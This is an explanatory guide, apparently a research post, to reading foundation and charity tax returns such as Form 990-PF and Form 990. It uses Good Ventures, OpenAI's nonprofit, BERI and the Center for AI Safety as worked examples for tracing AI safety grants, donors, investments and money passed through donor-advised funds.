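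One of the main reasons to read a foundation's return is that it names foreign recipients. A US public charity that paid AI Safety Support and Modulo would have left their names out of its return. Good Ventures's return gives their names and addresses, and it lists two further payments to AI Safety Support. One was $197,960 for work on measuring situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) in machine learning models. The other was $146,165 for a training programme for alignment engineers. AI Safety Support received $1,323,205 in all.

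The country codes on the return are easy to misread. Australia is AS, Austria is AU, and Germany is GM, not DE. A program that treats AU as Australia would list a Vienna animal welfare group as Australian and miss AI Safety Support, which is in Sydney.

The purposes listed for grants are often too short to be much help. The four RAND payments make up about a twelfth of the foundation's cash grants for the year, and the purpose of each is "general support". The $23.8 million that the foundation had approved for RAND but not yet paid has the same purpose. RAND studies defence, health, education and many other subjects, so the return can't show how much of this money was for work on AI.

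Sometimes a grant's stated purpose differs from what the recipient's name suggests. Redwood Research is an AI safety laboratory, but the $3 million it received was for a co-working space for people concerned with humanity's long-run future. Someone who classified grants by recipient would count this one as technical research.

Similar names can cause larger errors. The Alignment Research Center is often called ARC, and the list also has a $3 million grant to "ARC Research Institute" in Palo Alto, which appears to be the Arc Institute, a biomedical research organisation. Counting both as AI safety grants would more than triple the true figure of $1.25 million.

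Keyword searches also miss a lot. Stanford received $700,000 for research on honesty in language models and New York University received $1 million for work on language model alignment, but neither grant's stated purpose contains the term "AI". Other university grants have purposes such as "research and lab support", which could describe almost any science. Text extracted from the PDF can also have stray spaces between letters, so a search for "artificial" can miss entries such as the one for a $92,000 fellowship grant to the Brookings Institution. Reading all 262 entries for organisations takes an hour or two and is safer than searching.

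For some grants, the listed recipient only hosts the project described in the grant's purpose. For instance, the Players Philanthropy Fund received $463,693 for work on misalignment in language models, but it is a fiscal sponsor, and the list doesn't name the people doing the work. The funder's grant database may include some of these missing details.

### Expenditure responsibility: dates and progress reports

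A private foundation normally owes a tax on a grant to a company, a foreign group or another foundation unless it takes expenditure responsibility, which means monitoring the spending and collecting reports from the grantee. The foundation reports in Part VI-B whether it made such grants and, if so, gives the details in an attached statement.

The statement in Good Ventures' return has 35 entries, including one for every recipient marked NC or PF in the status column of the list of payments. Modulo therefore has an entry, which gives a grant date of 22 November 2022. AI Safety Support has no entry, and the return gives no date for any of the three payments it received.

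The entries for Metaculus, a company that runs a forecasting website, show why the statement is worth reading beside the grant list:

| Grant date | Amount in the statement | Payments | Spent, according to the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 May 2022 | $5,500,000 | $2,750,000 on 27 May 2022 and $2,750,000 on 5 January 2023 | $1,598,326 |
| 9 May 2023 | $1,500,000 | No separate dates | $0, with no report received |

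The first payment of the first grant fell in the previous fiscal year, so the grant list for the year to June 2023 includes only $2.75 million of that grant. The second grant brings the total paid to Metaculus that year to $4.25 million. A reader who used the amounts in the statement would get $7 million.

The amounts aren't always the full award. The statement leaves out another $1.5 million the foundation had approved for Metaculus, apparently as part of the second grant, and it also leaves out Modulo's second instalment. The "grant amount" column therefore seems to show what the foundation has paid so far.

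The statement keeps listing older grants until the grantee has finished reporting, so it can also show payments from earlier years. This can help when an earlier return is missing from the public databases. The oldest entry is a grant from January 2019.

The columns on spending are less reliable. In all 35 entries, Good Ventures reported that the grantee had not diverted any money, but it left the verification columns blank. Its answers may therefore rest on the grantees' own reports, and in 12 entries it stated that no report had arrived. Modulo's report was still missing about 18 months after its grant. The return lists Modulo's spending as $0, more likely because the report was missing than because the research company spent nothing.

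Comparing the statement with the grant list also exposes mistakes. The purpose of a $901,652 grant to a French group is "farm animal warfare" in the grant list and "farm animal welfare" in the statement. An Australian food institute appears to have spent $399,656 out of a $250,000 grant. The larger figure may include money from another source, but the return includes no explanation.

### Payments and connections outside the grant list

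A foundation can pay a research group as a contractor instead of giving it a grant. Part VII names the five contractors that the foundation paid most for professional services. In the year to June 2023, Good Ventures paid Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that works on several causes, $690,000 for "project consulting". Rethink Priorities also received a $1,960,000 grant for Epoch, an AI research group that it hosted at the time. A reader who searched only the grant list would miss the consulting payment, which was about a quarter of the $2.65 million total.

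The consulting fee may have been unrelated to AI, since the two-word description could fit any of the foundation's causes. Contractors' names can also mislead. Value Aligned Research Advisors sounds like an AI alignment group, but the foundation paid it $1.56 million to manage investments. Five more contractors received over $50,000 each, but the foundation doesn't have to name them on the form.

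Part VIII-B covers program-related investments, which are loans or share purchases a foundation makes mainly for charitable reasons. Good Ventures reported none, but another foundation could support an AI safety company this way.

Foundations can also get grant money back. Good Ventures recorded the return of $2,202,899 in grants it had paid in earlier years, but didn't name the grantees. A grant in an old list may therefore have ended up smaller than it appears, and later filings won't necessarily show which one.

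Two sets of yes-or-no questions help with tracing money further:

- Part VI-A, line 12 asks whether the foundation paid into a donor-advised fund that it or its insiders could advise. Good Ventures answered no. A yes would tell the reader to look for an attached statement and then for the fund's sponsor.
- Part XVI, where Good Ventures names the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, also asks about transfers, loans, shared employees and shared facilities. Good Ventures answered no to all of these, so the return gives no evidence that money passed between the two that year.

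### Who gave the money, and how much the foundation had to spend

Good Ventures lists two contributors on its public Schedule B. Dustin Moskovitz gave $1,911,246,067, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, gave $161,864. These amounts add up to the total contributions on the return's first page, so the list includes every donor.

Almost all of Moskovitz's gift was publicly traded securities worth $1.907 billion, which the foundation received on 15 June 2023. Only two weeks of the fiscal year remained, so the gift can't have paid for many of that year's grants. Contributions rise and fall much more than grants do, as ProPublica's figures show:

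| Year to June | Contributions received | Charitable disbursements |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $170.5 million | $343.6 million |
| 2023 | $1,911.4 million | $337.7 million |
| 2024 | $801.2 million | $377.4 million |

Someone who saw only the contributions might think that the foundation's giving had grown elevenfold in 2023, when it had actually fallen slightly.

The Future of Life Institute's payment is harder to interpret. Nonprofits that raise money themselves don't usually give to a foundation with billions of dollars, and private foundations don't complete the only part of Schedule B that covers a gift's purpose. The purpose might appear in the grant list on the institute's own return for the period.

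Parts IX to XII show how much the foundation had to distribute. A private foundation generally has to pay out about 5% of its investment assets each year, and the calculation for Good Ventures went as follows:

1. Its assets averaged $4.477 billion over the year. The form deducts 1.5% of this for cash held for charitable work, which left $4.410 billion.
2. Five per cent of that was $220.5 million.
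3. After subtracting $25.9 million in taxes and adding the $2.2 million of returned grants, the required amount was $196.8 million.

Good Ventures made $337.7 million in qualifying distributions, $140.9 million more than the payout rule required. It could carry that excess forward, and with the previous year's excess it had $270.5 million to count towards later requirements. The payout rule therefore doesn't explain the size of its grants. The foundation could have cut its giving sharply the following year, to AI safety or anything else, and still have met the requirement.

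### Investments in AI companies

A private foundation also attaches a list of its investments, which can show whether a funder of AI safety work has a financial interest in the industry. At the end of June 2023, Good Ventures owned shares worth $2.41 billion. Its five largest holdings in AI developers and the chip industry were:

| Company | Value of shares |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | $280.6 million |
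| Nvidia | $278.3 million |
| Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing | $226.4 million |
| Alphabet, Google's parent company | $192.8 million |
| ASML, which makes chipmaking machines | $135.3 million |

These five made up 46% of the foundation's shares. The portfolio doesn't seem to have simply followed the market, though any large investor would have owned some of the five. Apple was then the world's most valuable company, but Good Ventures held only $6.8 million of its shares, about a fortieth of its holding in Nvidia. I think the foundation or its managers probably made a deliberate bet on AI and chips, although their reasons aren't in the return.

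Such a bet means that the foundation stood to gain if AI companies prospered, which is relevant when it funds research or policy work that might affect them. It doesn't show that the foundation's grants served its investments. The list covers only one day's holdings, so it can't show how long the foundation had held the shares or whether it sold them soon afterwards.

The list of shares includes some private companies, such as Impossible Foods and Helion Energy, but another $2.34 billion, or 40% of the foundation's assets, appears only by category. This includes $847.1 million in private equity and $173.3 million in venture capital, with no funds or companies named. The list of shares doesn't include the AI developer Anthropic, but that doesn't rule out a stake held through one of these funds.

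### Grants to individuals

Good Ventures lists each of its 202 payments to individuals under the recipient's name. They total $8.5 million, or 2.6% of its cash grants, and average about $42,000. They range from prizes and stipends of about $1,000 to fellowships of over $100,000.

At least $1,712,368 of this supported AI research, through 25 payments under the foundation's AI Fellows Program. The total may be higher, because 69 other payments are described only as "educational scholarship" or "research scholarship." Some recipients of technology policy fellowships or scholarships for work on the long-term future may also be AI researchers.

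Because the names of individual recipients are public, people outside the IRS can check that a foundation isn't paying its founders' relatives. The form asks for any relationship between each individual and the foundation's managers or major donors, and Good Ventures wrote "none" in every case.

The people who lose privacy are often students or early in their careers. Anyone who searches for their names may find how much they received, in which year and from whom. A person who later works in government or at an AI company could have to explain a scholarship from years before. If a public charity had funded them, its return would have shown only a combined total. Good Ventures protects its grantees slightly by listing its own address instead of theirs.

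Researchers can answer most questions about AI safety funding with counts and totals for each programme, so a published analysis can leave out individual recipients' names, even though they are legally public. Naming someone makes sense mainly when the payment itself is the issue, as with an undisclosed conflict of interest.

### The two newer returns

For the year to June 2024, Grantable counts 493 grants worth $357.5 million, 11% more than the year before. They include $617,000 to AI Safety Support for research projects, less than half what the group received the previous year.

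Most of Good Ventures' money goes to causes other than AI safety. According to the OECD's *Development Co‑operation Profiles*, the foundation provided $203.4 million for international development in 2024. The total on one of its returns is therefore a very poor estimate of its support for AI safety.

Kindora has grants from what is probably the return for the year to June 2025. One purpose supports that date: a payment for the winter 2024–25 cohort of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The list covers only large grants, down to about $1.5 million, and these are some of those related to AI:

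| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| MATS Research | Winter 2024–25 cohort | $4,558,450 in two payments |
| RAND Corporation | General support | $4,500,000 in two payments |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Research on trends in AI and computing | $3,808,574 in two payments |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | General support | $2,500,000 |
| University of California, Berkeley | Center for Human-Compatible AI | $2,472,844 |
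| Pattern Labs | Software tools and analysis for global security | $2,266,667 |
| Meridian Impact | Fellowships on risks from advanced AI | $2,097,652 |
| Safe AI London | General support | $1,647,005 |

RAND's two payments are far below the $26.7 million it received in the year to June 2023, though smaller payments could be missing from Kindora's list. Pattern Labs tests the security of AI models, but here too the stated purpose doesn't show the connection with AI. Kindora's figures, like those on any grant-search site, are leads to check against the return itself.

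### A checklist for any Form 990-PF

1. Take the cash total from Part I, line 25, column (d), and check that the list of payments in Part XIV adds up to it.
2. Read every recipient and purpose, and check unfamiliar names before classifying them.
3. Keep the list of future payments separate, and look for those payments in later returns.
4. For recipients marked NC or PF, look for dates and reports in the expenditure-responsibility statement.
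5. Search for the same groups among the contractors in Part VII and the investments in Part VIII-B.
6. Compare the contributors on Schedule B with the total on the first page, and look at several years together.
7. Check Part VI-A for donor-advised funds and Part XVI for related advocacy groups.
8. When reading the list of shares, note how much the foundation holds in investments with no company names.
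9. Report grants to individuals as counts and totals.

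## Reading a public charity's return

The public can learn less about grants from a public charity's Form 990 than from a foundation's return, and much less about donors. Two returns for 2024 show how much a reader can still learn, one from OpenAI's nonprofit and one from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that helps university researchers who study threats to humanity's survival.

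### Grants to US organisations

OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 carries the name "OpenAI Foundation fka OpenAI Inc", because the nonprofit changed its name in October 2025, three weeks before it signed the return. It reported $7,610,333 in grants, up from $2,641,712 in 2023. Schedule I, the list of grants to US organisations, has 22 entries:

| Stated purpose | Recipients | Amount |
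|---|---|---|
| Superalignment research | 12 universities and institutes, and EleutherAI | $4,927,000 |
| AI Safety Fund | Meridian Prime | $1,000,000 |
| Research to ensure AI safety | Center for AI Safety | $333,333 |
| Education, farming, economic opportunity and other purposes | Six organisations | $1,350,000 |

"Superalignment" is OpenAI's word for keeping AI systems safe once they are much more capable than people. The first three rows add up to $6,260,333, so 82% of the nonprofit's grant money that year had a stated purpose related to AI safety. These descriptions are more useful than the "general support" on many of Good Ventures' grants, but they don't name a project or a researcher. Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley each received $950,000, which could have paid for one large project or several small ones.

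The AI Safety Fund probably passes the money on to other recipients, since funds normally make grants. Schedule I gives Meridian Prime's EIN, so a reader can look up its return. The EINs are the main advantage of Schedule I over a foundation's grant list. They make it easy to check whether Meridian Prime is the same organisation as Meridian Impact, which appears among Good Ventures' grantees. They also help when filers describe the same recipient differently. For example, Good Ventures classed Berkeley as a government body, while OpenAI classed it as a 501(c)(3) organisation.

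Under the instructions, filers should enter one total for each recipient on Schedule I, but they don't always do so. OpenAI listed the University of Michigan twice, for $102,000 and $170,000. A program that kept only one row per EIN would lose one of these amounts. OpenAI's count of 21 charitable and government recipients includes Michigan twice. The whole schedule also appears twice in the PDF, and only one copy should go into the total.

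A reader can work out how much money the $5,000 threshold leaves out by subtracting the cash and noncash grants in Part II of Schedule I from the figure for US organisations in Part IX, line 1. The difference is zero for both OpenAI and BERI, so neither made grants too small for the schedule to list.

Public charities face much lighter rules on grants than private foundations do. For example, OpenAI's nonprofit gave $500,000 to Turnio PBC, a company, for work on language models in education, health and economics. A private foundation would normally have had to monitor that grant and publish its date and what the company reported spending, but OpenAI's return has only one line for it.

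The amounts in Schedule I can include money a charity has promised but not yet paid. Under the IRS instructions, a charity that uses accrual accounting and follows the usual nonprofit standards reports a multi-year grant at its present value in the year it makes the grant. Suppose it promises a research group $1 million now and $1 million in each of the next two years. At a discount rate of 5%, the first return would show $1 million + $952,381 + $907,029, or about $2.86 million. The remaining $140,000 or so would appear over the next two years as the present value of the unpaid instalments rose. A reader who mistook the first figure for cash paid that year would think the group's funding had then collapsed.

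### Individuals and foreign recipients

BERI gave $193,600 to individuals in the United States in 2024, according to a copy of its return on Siviq, a site that republishes nonprofit filings. For such grants, a charity has to report only the type of assistance, the number of people and the total on Schedule I.

Grants abroad go on Schedule F. A charity completes its general section if it has more than $10,000 in revenue or expenses from activities outside the United States, or foreign investments of at least $100,000. BERI's schedule has separate rows for grants and for its own work abroad:

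| Region | Grants | BERI's own programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | $254,933 | $171,223 |
| North America, outside the US | $8,800 | $73,425 |
| East Asia and the Pacific | $13,067 | $59,824 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | $9,200 | None listed |
| South America | None listed | $20,000 |
| Russia and neighbouring states | None listed | $10,500 |
| South Asia | None listed | $8,526 |

Another part of the schedule shows that 62 foreign individuals received prizes worth $66,000, including 35 people in Europe who shared $34,933. Subtracting the European prizes from the European grants leaves exactly $220,000, which must have gone to one or more organisations. The return doesn't name them, so that information would have to come from BERI, the recipients or another public record.

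A US intermediary's name can also be missing from the return. If a charity pays an American organisation to fund a particular foreign group, the IRS tells the charity to report the payment on Schedule F instead of Schedule I. Similarly, the charity should include a payment to a university for one particular student in the totals for individuals, not in the list of organisations. A university's absence from that list is therefore weak evidence that it received no money.

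### Support that isn't a grant

Grants made up a third of BERI's spending in 2024. BERI describes its main strategy as giving university research groups free services and support, most of which does not appear in a grant list.

| Programme | Total spending | Grants | Other spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS training programme | $3,219,325 | $1,633,000 | $1,586,325 |
| Main university collaborations | $3,732,201 | $854,055 | $2,878,146 |
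| Trial university collaborations | $196,602 | $54,600 | $142,002 |
| Total | $7,148,128 | $2,541,655 | $4,606,473 |

BERI spent 77% of the money in its two collaboration programmes on things other than grants. The return lists seven universities whose research groups BERI helped through the main programme: Berkeley, MIT, Oxford, Cambridge, Massachusetts Amherst, Stanford and Princeton. Of the five US universities, only Stanford has an entry in Schedule I, for $250,000, so a search for grants to Berkeley or MIT would find nothing from BERI.

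The expense table gives some idea of what the groups received. Across all its programmes, BERI spent $1.21 million on outside services, $1.18 million on travel, and smaller sums on computing, office space and conferences. The return doesn't divide these costs by university. It names only one contractor, a studio that received $108,834, because Form 990 requires names only for the five highest-paid contractors that received more than $100,000. Most of the money for outside services therefore went to people and firms the return doesn't identify.

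The five grants to US organisations have the same stated purpose, "sub grant award". The largest, $1,521,400, went to MATS Research, whose training programme BERI also describes as one of its own. The programme seems to have been moving into a separate charity. BERI's grants tripled from $847,312 in 2023, and the payment to MATS Research accounts for 90% of the increase, so most of the apparent growth in BERI's grantmaking may just be the transfer of a programme it already ran.

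### What the return shows about donors

BERI reported $4,943,622 in contributions for 2024. In Siviq's copy of its donor list, Schedule B, the word "RESTRICTED" replaces every name, address and amount. Gift amounts are normally public, so the electronic data can leave out more than the IRS rules require. Anyone who wants to match gift amounts with a foundation's grants can look for a PDF or ask the charity for a copy with only the identifying details removed.

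Schedule A, which tests whether a charity has enough public support, is easier to get and can reveal something about large donors. Line 5 of Part II takes each private donor's gifts over five years and counts only the part above 2% of the charity's total support. BERI's figures work like this:

1. Its total support for 2020 to 2024 was $24,596,942, and 2% of that is $491,939.
2. It reported $2,674,061 in gifts above the 2% limit.
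3. If all of the excess came from one donor, that donor gave $2,674,061 + $491,939, which is exactly $3,166,000.

If two donors had exceeded the limit, their combined gifts would be $3,657,939, which isn't a round number. BERI therefore very probably had one private donor who gave $3,166,000 over the five years. The donor could be a person, a company or a private foundation. If it is a foundation, its returns should list payments to BERI totaling about that amount. Line 5 excludes gifts from governments and publicly supported charities, so it wouldn't count a gift from a typical DAF sponsor, however large.

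The same line helps narrow down the source of an unusual gift to OpenAI's nonprofit, which reported contributions of $1,611 in 2022, $5,023,159 in 2023 and $4,433 in 2024. OpenAI entered zero on line 5, which means no private donor gave more than $177,377 over the five years. The 2023 total would have required at least 29 private donors, which is hard to believe when the totals for 2022 and 2024 are so small. Unless OpenAI filled in the line wrongly, the money more likely came from a publicly supported charity, perhaps a DAF sponsor acting on a donor's recommendation.

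### The argument over donors' names

Congress began requiring charities to report large donors to the IRS in 1969, partly because of fears that rich families were using foundations to avoid tax. Advocacy groups also had to give the IRS their donors' names until a 2020 Treasury regulation, T.D. 9898, ended the requirement. A federal court had thrown out an earlier version of the regulation because the IRS hadn't first asked for public comment.

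The rule changed what the IRS has on file but didn't change what the public can see. Supporters argued that the agency didn't need the names for its ordinary work and might leak them. Critics replied that the IRS would have more trouble spotting illegal foreign money or a donor who profited from a group's activities, because it would have to suspect a problem before it knew whose names to ask for.

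California required charities that raised money in the state to send its attorney general the same donor list they sent to the IRS. Two conservative charities sued, and in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) the Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down the requirement for all charities.

Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that people may stop supporting a cause if they fear exposure, even when only officials are meant to see their names. The Court had protected the membership lists of the civil rights group NAACP on similar grounds in 1958. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation had evidence of threats against its supporters, and California had accidentally put nearly 2,000 confidential donor lists online. The state collected lists from tens of thousands of charities but rarely used them to start an investigation, and it could have asked for individual lists when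 needed.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in her dissent that most donors face no such danger and many are happy to have their gifts known. She would have protected the charities that could show a real risk and kept the rule for the rest. She also argued that the lists helped the state detect fraud and self-dealing.

The ruling left the federal requirement for charities in place. It also didn't take any records away from the public, because California was supposed to keep the lists secret. The IRS still warns charities not to attach Schedule B to a state filing unless the state specifically asks for it, since a state might publish it by mistake.

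An employee of an AI company might reasonably want to support one of its critics without their employer finding out. But someone with a large stake in an AI company might also fund groups that work on regulating it, and the public has good reason to want to know that. The case for disclosure is stronger for a gift of several million dollars than for one of $5,000, because the larger gift can do much more to shape what a group works on.

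### What researchers found in the confidential lists

Very few people can study Schedule B with donors' names included. Duquette, Kanter and Karol did so in *"B" is for "Big Gifts"* (2026), using data inside a secure IRS system. Karol worked at the Treasury during the research. The study covers lists that public charities filed from 2010 to 2023 and sorts the donors into individuals, foundations, companies and governments.

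Schedule B doesn't list donors' taxpayer numbers, so the researchers classified donors by name. They labelled donors whose names contained obvious clues and used these to train a statistical classifier, which separately estimated the probability that each remaining name belonged to each of four groups. For each group, they multiplied that probability by the probabilities that the name did not belong to the other three, then chose the group with the highest result.

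Suppose the first estimates for a name are 0.8 for a foundation, 0.3 for a company, 0.1 for an individual and 0.05 for a government. The foundation score is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.48. The company score is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.05, so the method classifies the donor as a foundation. The researchers also checked samples and the largest donors by hand.

Direct gifts from individuals were only a tiny share of the money from major donors, those who gave a charity at least $5,000 in a year. Most of the money came from foundations, governments and companies, whose giving grew between 2010 and 2023 after adjusting for inflation. Their giving jumped in 2020, during the pandemic, and hadn't returned to its earlier trend by 2023. Foundations favoured the largest charities and gave more to education than to any other field. At least 40% of the large donations from individuals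 and from foundations crossed state lines, as did more than half of those from companies.

The results for recent years are the most reliable, because the data cover only about half of the filings for 2010 but nearly all from 2020. The categories are also broad: "foundations" include donor-advised funds, because the researchers often couldn't tell the two apart by name, and "companies" include LLCs, so a billionaire's private LLC would count as a company.

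If an AI safety charity's hidden donor is a private foundation, the gift may be easy to find on the foundation's own return. But Duquette and colleagues count DAFs as foundations, so their study can't show how much of the money is traceable. It also has no separate results for AI safety, where a few donors give much of the money and the pattern could be quite different.

### Related organisations and officers' pay

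Three parts of a charity's Form 990 can reveal a connection with an advocacy arm:

- Schedule R names related tax-exempt organisations, with their EINs and the section of the tax code that covers each one. It also asks about grants, loans, shared offices and shared employees.
- Part VII lists directors, officers and the best-paid staff. It has separate columns for their pay from the charity and from related organisations, and it shows how many hours a week they work for each.
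- Schedule J gives more detail on the pay of some of these people, including anyone who received more than $150,000 from the charity and its related organisations together.

Suppose a charity's director works 25 hours a week for the charity, which pays her $100,000, and 15 for its advocacy arm, which pays her $60,000. Part VII would show both amounts, and Schedule R would name the advocacy arm. If the charity also gave the advocacy arm money, the answer on Part IV, line 36 should be "yes".

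"Related" generally means that one organisation controls the other or that the same people control both. Two groups with the same founder but different board majorities may not mention each other. BERI reported no related organisations.

OpenAI's 2024 return uses the same schedules to report a charity's ties to a business. Schedule R lists 13 related companies and no related tax-exempt organisation, so it gives no sign of an advocacy arm. The nonprofit's eight independent directors received $971,226 from related organisations and nothing from the nonprofit. Sam Altman, its chief executive, worked five hours a week for the nonprofit and 35 for related organisations, which paid him $65,638.

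OpenAI's companies therefore paid the directors who oversaw them on the charity's behalf. The cash figures may also understate what some people gained, because three of those listed had a share in future profits, which counts as worth nothing on the day a company grants it.

The return's description of the nonprofit's achievements also needs careful reading, because it includes the video model Sora and the free release of the language model o1-mini, although the companies developed both models. The nonprofit itself had one employee and spent $7.8 million, almost all of it on grants.

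### OpenAI's return for 2025

On 1 December 2026, about two weeks after the extended deadline, *The New York Times* reported on the nonprofit's next return. According to figures quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the OpenAI Foundation held $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares at the end of 2025. It awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year.

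A year earlier, its balance sheet showed total assets of only $14.7 million. The nonprofit already controlled OpenAI and had a claim on profits above a cap, but it recorded no value for its investments. The restructuring of October 2025 gave it a stake with a measurable value. The increase therefore reflects that stake rather than $167 billion in donations, and most of the new wealth isn't cash it can immediately grant.

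The larger grant total doesn't seem to include much AI safety work. *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？* (理财随手记, 2026) reports that $40.5 million went to 208 US nonprofits through the People-First AI Fund, which supports community work and wider access to the benefits of AI. That would leave at most about $1 million for everything else, compared with the $6.3 million for AI safety in 2024. An AI system wrote the article from public information, so the figure needs checking against Schedule I. If the figure is right, the foundation's total giving rose more than fivefold while its AI safety funding fell by at least five sixths, unless some of the community grants also paid for AI safety work.

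The foundation has promised $25 billion, initially for health and for "AI resilience", its term for technical work that helps society cope safely with advanced AI. But as a public charity it doesn't have to meet the five per cent payout rule for private foundations. Five per cent of $167 billion would be about $8.4 billion a year, roughly 200 times what it awarded in 2025.

The foundation has approved $1 billion in grants over the past eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The return for 2026 should show how much of this went to AI resilience, and it will be due in November 2027 if the foundation takes the full extension again.

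## Tracing grants from donor-advised funds

A grant from a donor-advised fund is fairly easy to find because the sponsor has to list the charity that received it. No return links the grant to an account holder, so finding out who chose the charity is much harder and requires another source.

### From the donor to the charity

Suppose an engineer gives $1 million in shares to an account at a DAF sponsor in March and takes a tax deduction for that year. In October she recommends a grant of $600,000 to an AI safety group, and the sponsor pays it. Another account holder at the same sponsor recommends $150,000 for the same group.

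| Document | What it records | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's own tax return | Her $1 million gift to the sponsor | Nothing |
| The sponsor's Schedule B | Her name and gift, if the gift is large enough | The amount at most |
| The sponsor's Schedule D | Totals for all its accounts together | Everything |
| The sponsor's Schedule I | One entry of $750,000 for the group | Everything |
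| The group's Schedule B | $750,000 from the sponsor, if that is large enough | The amount at most |

The $600,000 doesn't appear in the table. The group may know who recommended it, because sponsors usually pass on the account holder's name unless she asks to stay anonymous, but the group's return doesn't include the name.

Even the IRS may not learn of a donor's gift from the DAF sponsor, because sponsors that qualify for the 2% rule don't have to list donors on Schedule B who gave less than 2% of the year's contributions. Daffy, a DAF sponsor popular with technology workers, had revenue of $197.2 million in 2024, according to Siviq. If nearly all of that was contributions and the 2% rule applies to Daffy, its threshold was close to $4 million, and a $1 million donor would not be listed.

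Schedule D gives only organisation-wide totals for donor-advised funds. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule D (Form 990)* (2024), a sponsor reports how many accounts it had at the end of the year, how much donors paid into them, how much it granted from them and how much they still held.

The grants figure in Schedule D also includes transfers between accounts at the same sponsor. If a mother moves $1 million to her daughter's account and the daughter then grants it to a research group, Schedule D shows $2 million in grants, although only $1 million left the sponsor. The grants in Part IX of the return are a better measure of what went to other organisations.

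The IRS doesn't count an account as a DAF if it pays only one named organisation. An account set up solely to support one AI safety laboratory would therefore go in a separate column, outside the main totals, though its grants still belong on Schedule I.

### Working back from the Center for AI Safety

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a San Francisco nonprofit that does research and trains AI safety researchers. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc* lists 12 grants to it from nine grantmakers, taken from returns that the site labels 2023 and 2024:

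| Grantmaker | 2023 | 2024 | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures Foundation | $9,185,729 | None listed | General support |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $1,455,200 | $1,050,540 | Sciences |
| Georgetown University | None listed | $360,869 | Subaward |
| OpenAI's nonprofit | None listed | $333,333 | Research to ensure AI safety |
| Vanguard Charitable | None listed | $216,000 | For recipient's exempt purpose |
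| Manifold for Charity | None listed | $190,000 | Removing hazardous knowledge from AIs |
| Vivian & Paul Olum Charitable Foundation | None listed | $100,000 | General |
| Daffy | $50,000 | $50,000 | General support of mission |
| Good Forever Foundation | None listed | $1,000 | General program support |
| Total | $10,690,929 | $2,301,742 | |

Silicon Valley Community Foundation, Vanguard Charitable and Daffy sponsor donor-advised funds (DAFs). Together they account for $2.8 million of the $13.0 million and 57% of the 2024 total. Some of that may not be DAF money, because a community foundation also makes grants from its own funds.

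The Good Ventures and OpenAI entries match those funders' returns, and Siviq's copy of Daffy's 2024 return lists the $50,000 grant. The figures for Silicon Valley and Vanguard come only from Grantable, so they need checking against Schedule I of each sponsor's return.

The sponsors' stated purposes do not help determine what the money was for. "Sciences" could equally describe a grant to a cancer laboratory. Daffy lists "General Support of Mission" as the purpose of its grants to churches and schools as well as to CAIS.

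Daffy's total for CAIS was exactly $50,000 in both years, which suggests that one account holder made the same gift each year. Silicon Valley's $1,050,540 is more likely to be the sum of several grants, since donors usually recommend round amounts.

### How much of the center's income remains unexplained

The 2023 figures for these grants are hard to compare with what CAIS received, because Good Ventures made its payments between July 2022 and June 2023, while CAIS uses the calendar year, according to Cause IQ. Some of that $9.2 million could belong in CAIS's accounts for 2022.

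For 2024, Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc* gives total revenue of $10.2 million. That may include interest and other income, so contributions could have been lower. The remainder depends on which other clues a reader accepts:

1. Subtracting Grantable's $2.3 million leaves $7.9 million, or 77% of revenue.
2. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety* has a $1 million grant from Jaan Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024. Another Longterm Wiki entry has $21,000 from the Future of Life Institute and $1,000 from a donor called Blake Borgeson. If CAIS received all of this in 2024, separately from the grants in the table, the remainder falls to $6.9 million.
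3. Impala puts the largest grant of 2024 at more than $1.9 million, which is bigger than any of Grantable's entries for that year. If this is another separate grant, the remainder is just under $5 million.

About half to three quarters of the revenue therefore has no identified source. That money can't all be attributed to DAFs, because it could also include direct gifts from individuals, grants from abroad and payments from companies.

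The second step could count some money twice. If Tallinn paid through a DAF, his $1 million could be part of the $1,050,540 from Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The two amounts are close, but nothing in either record connects them. Longterm Wiki marks its $1 million entry as needing attention.

The third step is uncertain too. Impala lists National Philanthropic Trust, another DAF sponsor, as a major funder of CAIS, but Grantable doesn't list the trust. The trust may have made the $1.9 million grant, though Impala's free page doesn't name the grantmaker.

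The remainder could be even smaller, because Impala also lists a Good Ventures grant to CAIS in 2025. If "2025" means the foundation's fiscal year ending in June 2025, Good Ventures could have paid the grant between July and December 2024, and it could be part of the $7.9 million.

The best way to narrow the range is to search the IRS's bulk data for CAIS's EIN, 88-1751310, and private foundations' returns for its name. This would find grants that one index or the other missed.

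The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which promotes AI policy, is a separate organisation from CAIS and files its own return. Siviq lists its 2024 revenue as $3,577,153. Counting that as CAIS income when repeating the exercise would make the unexplained amount look much larger than it is.

### Clues to who the donor was

The most reliable clue is usually a donor's own account of a payment already made. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's records, for example, list Tallinn as the source of particular grants. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety (CAIS)* lists another of his grants, for $289,000, in the fund's 2025 round. If a DAF sponsor's 2025 return listed exactly that amount for CAIS, it would be good evidence that Tallinn's money went through that sponsor.

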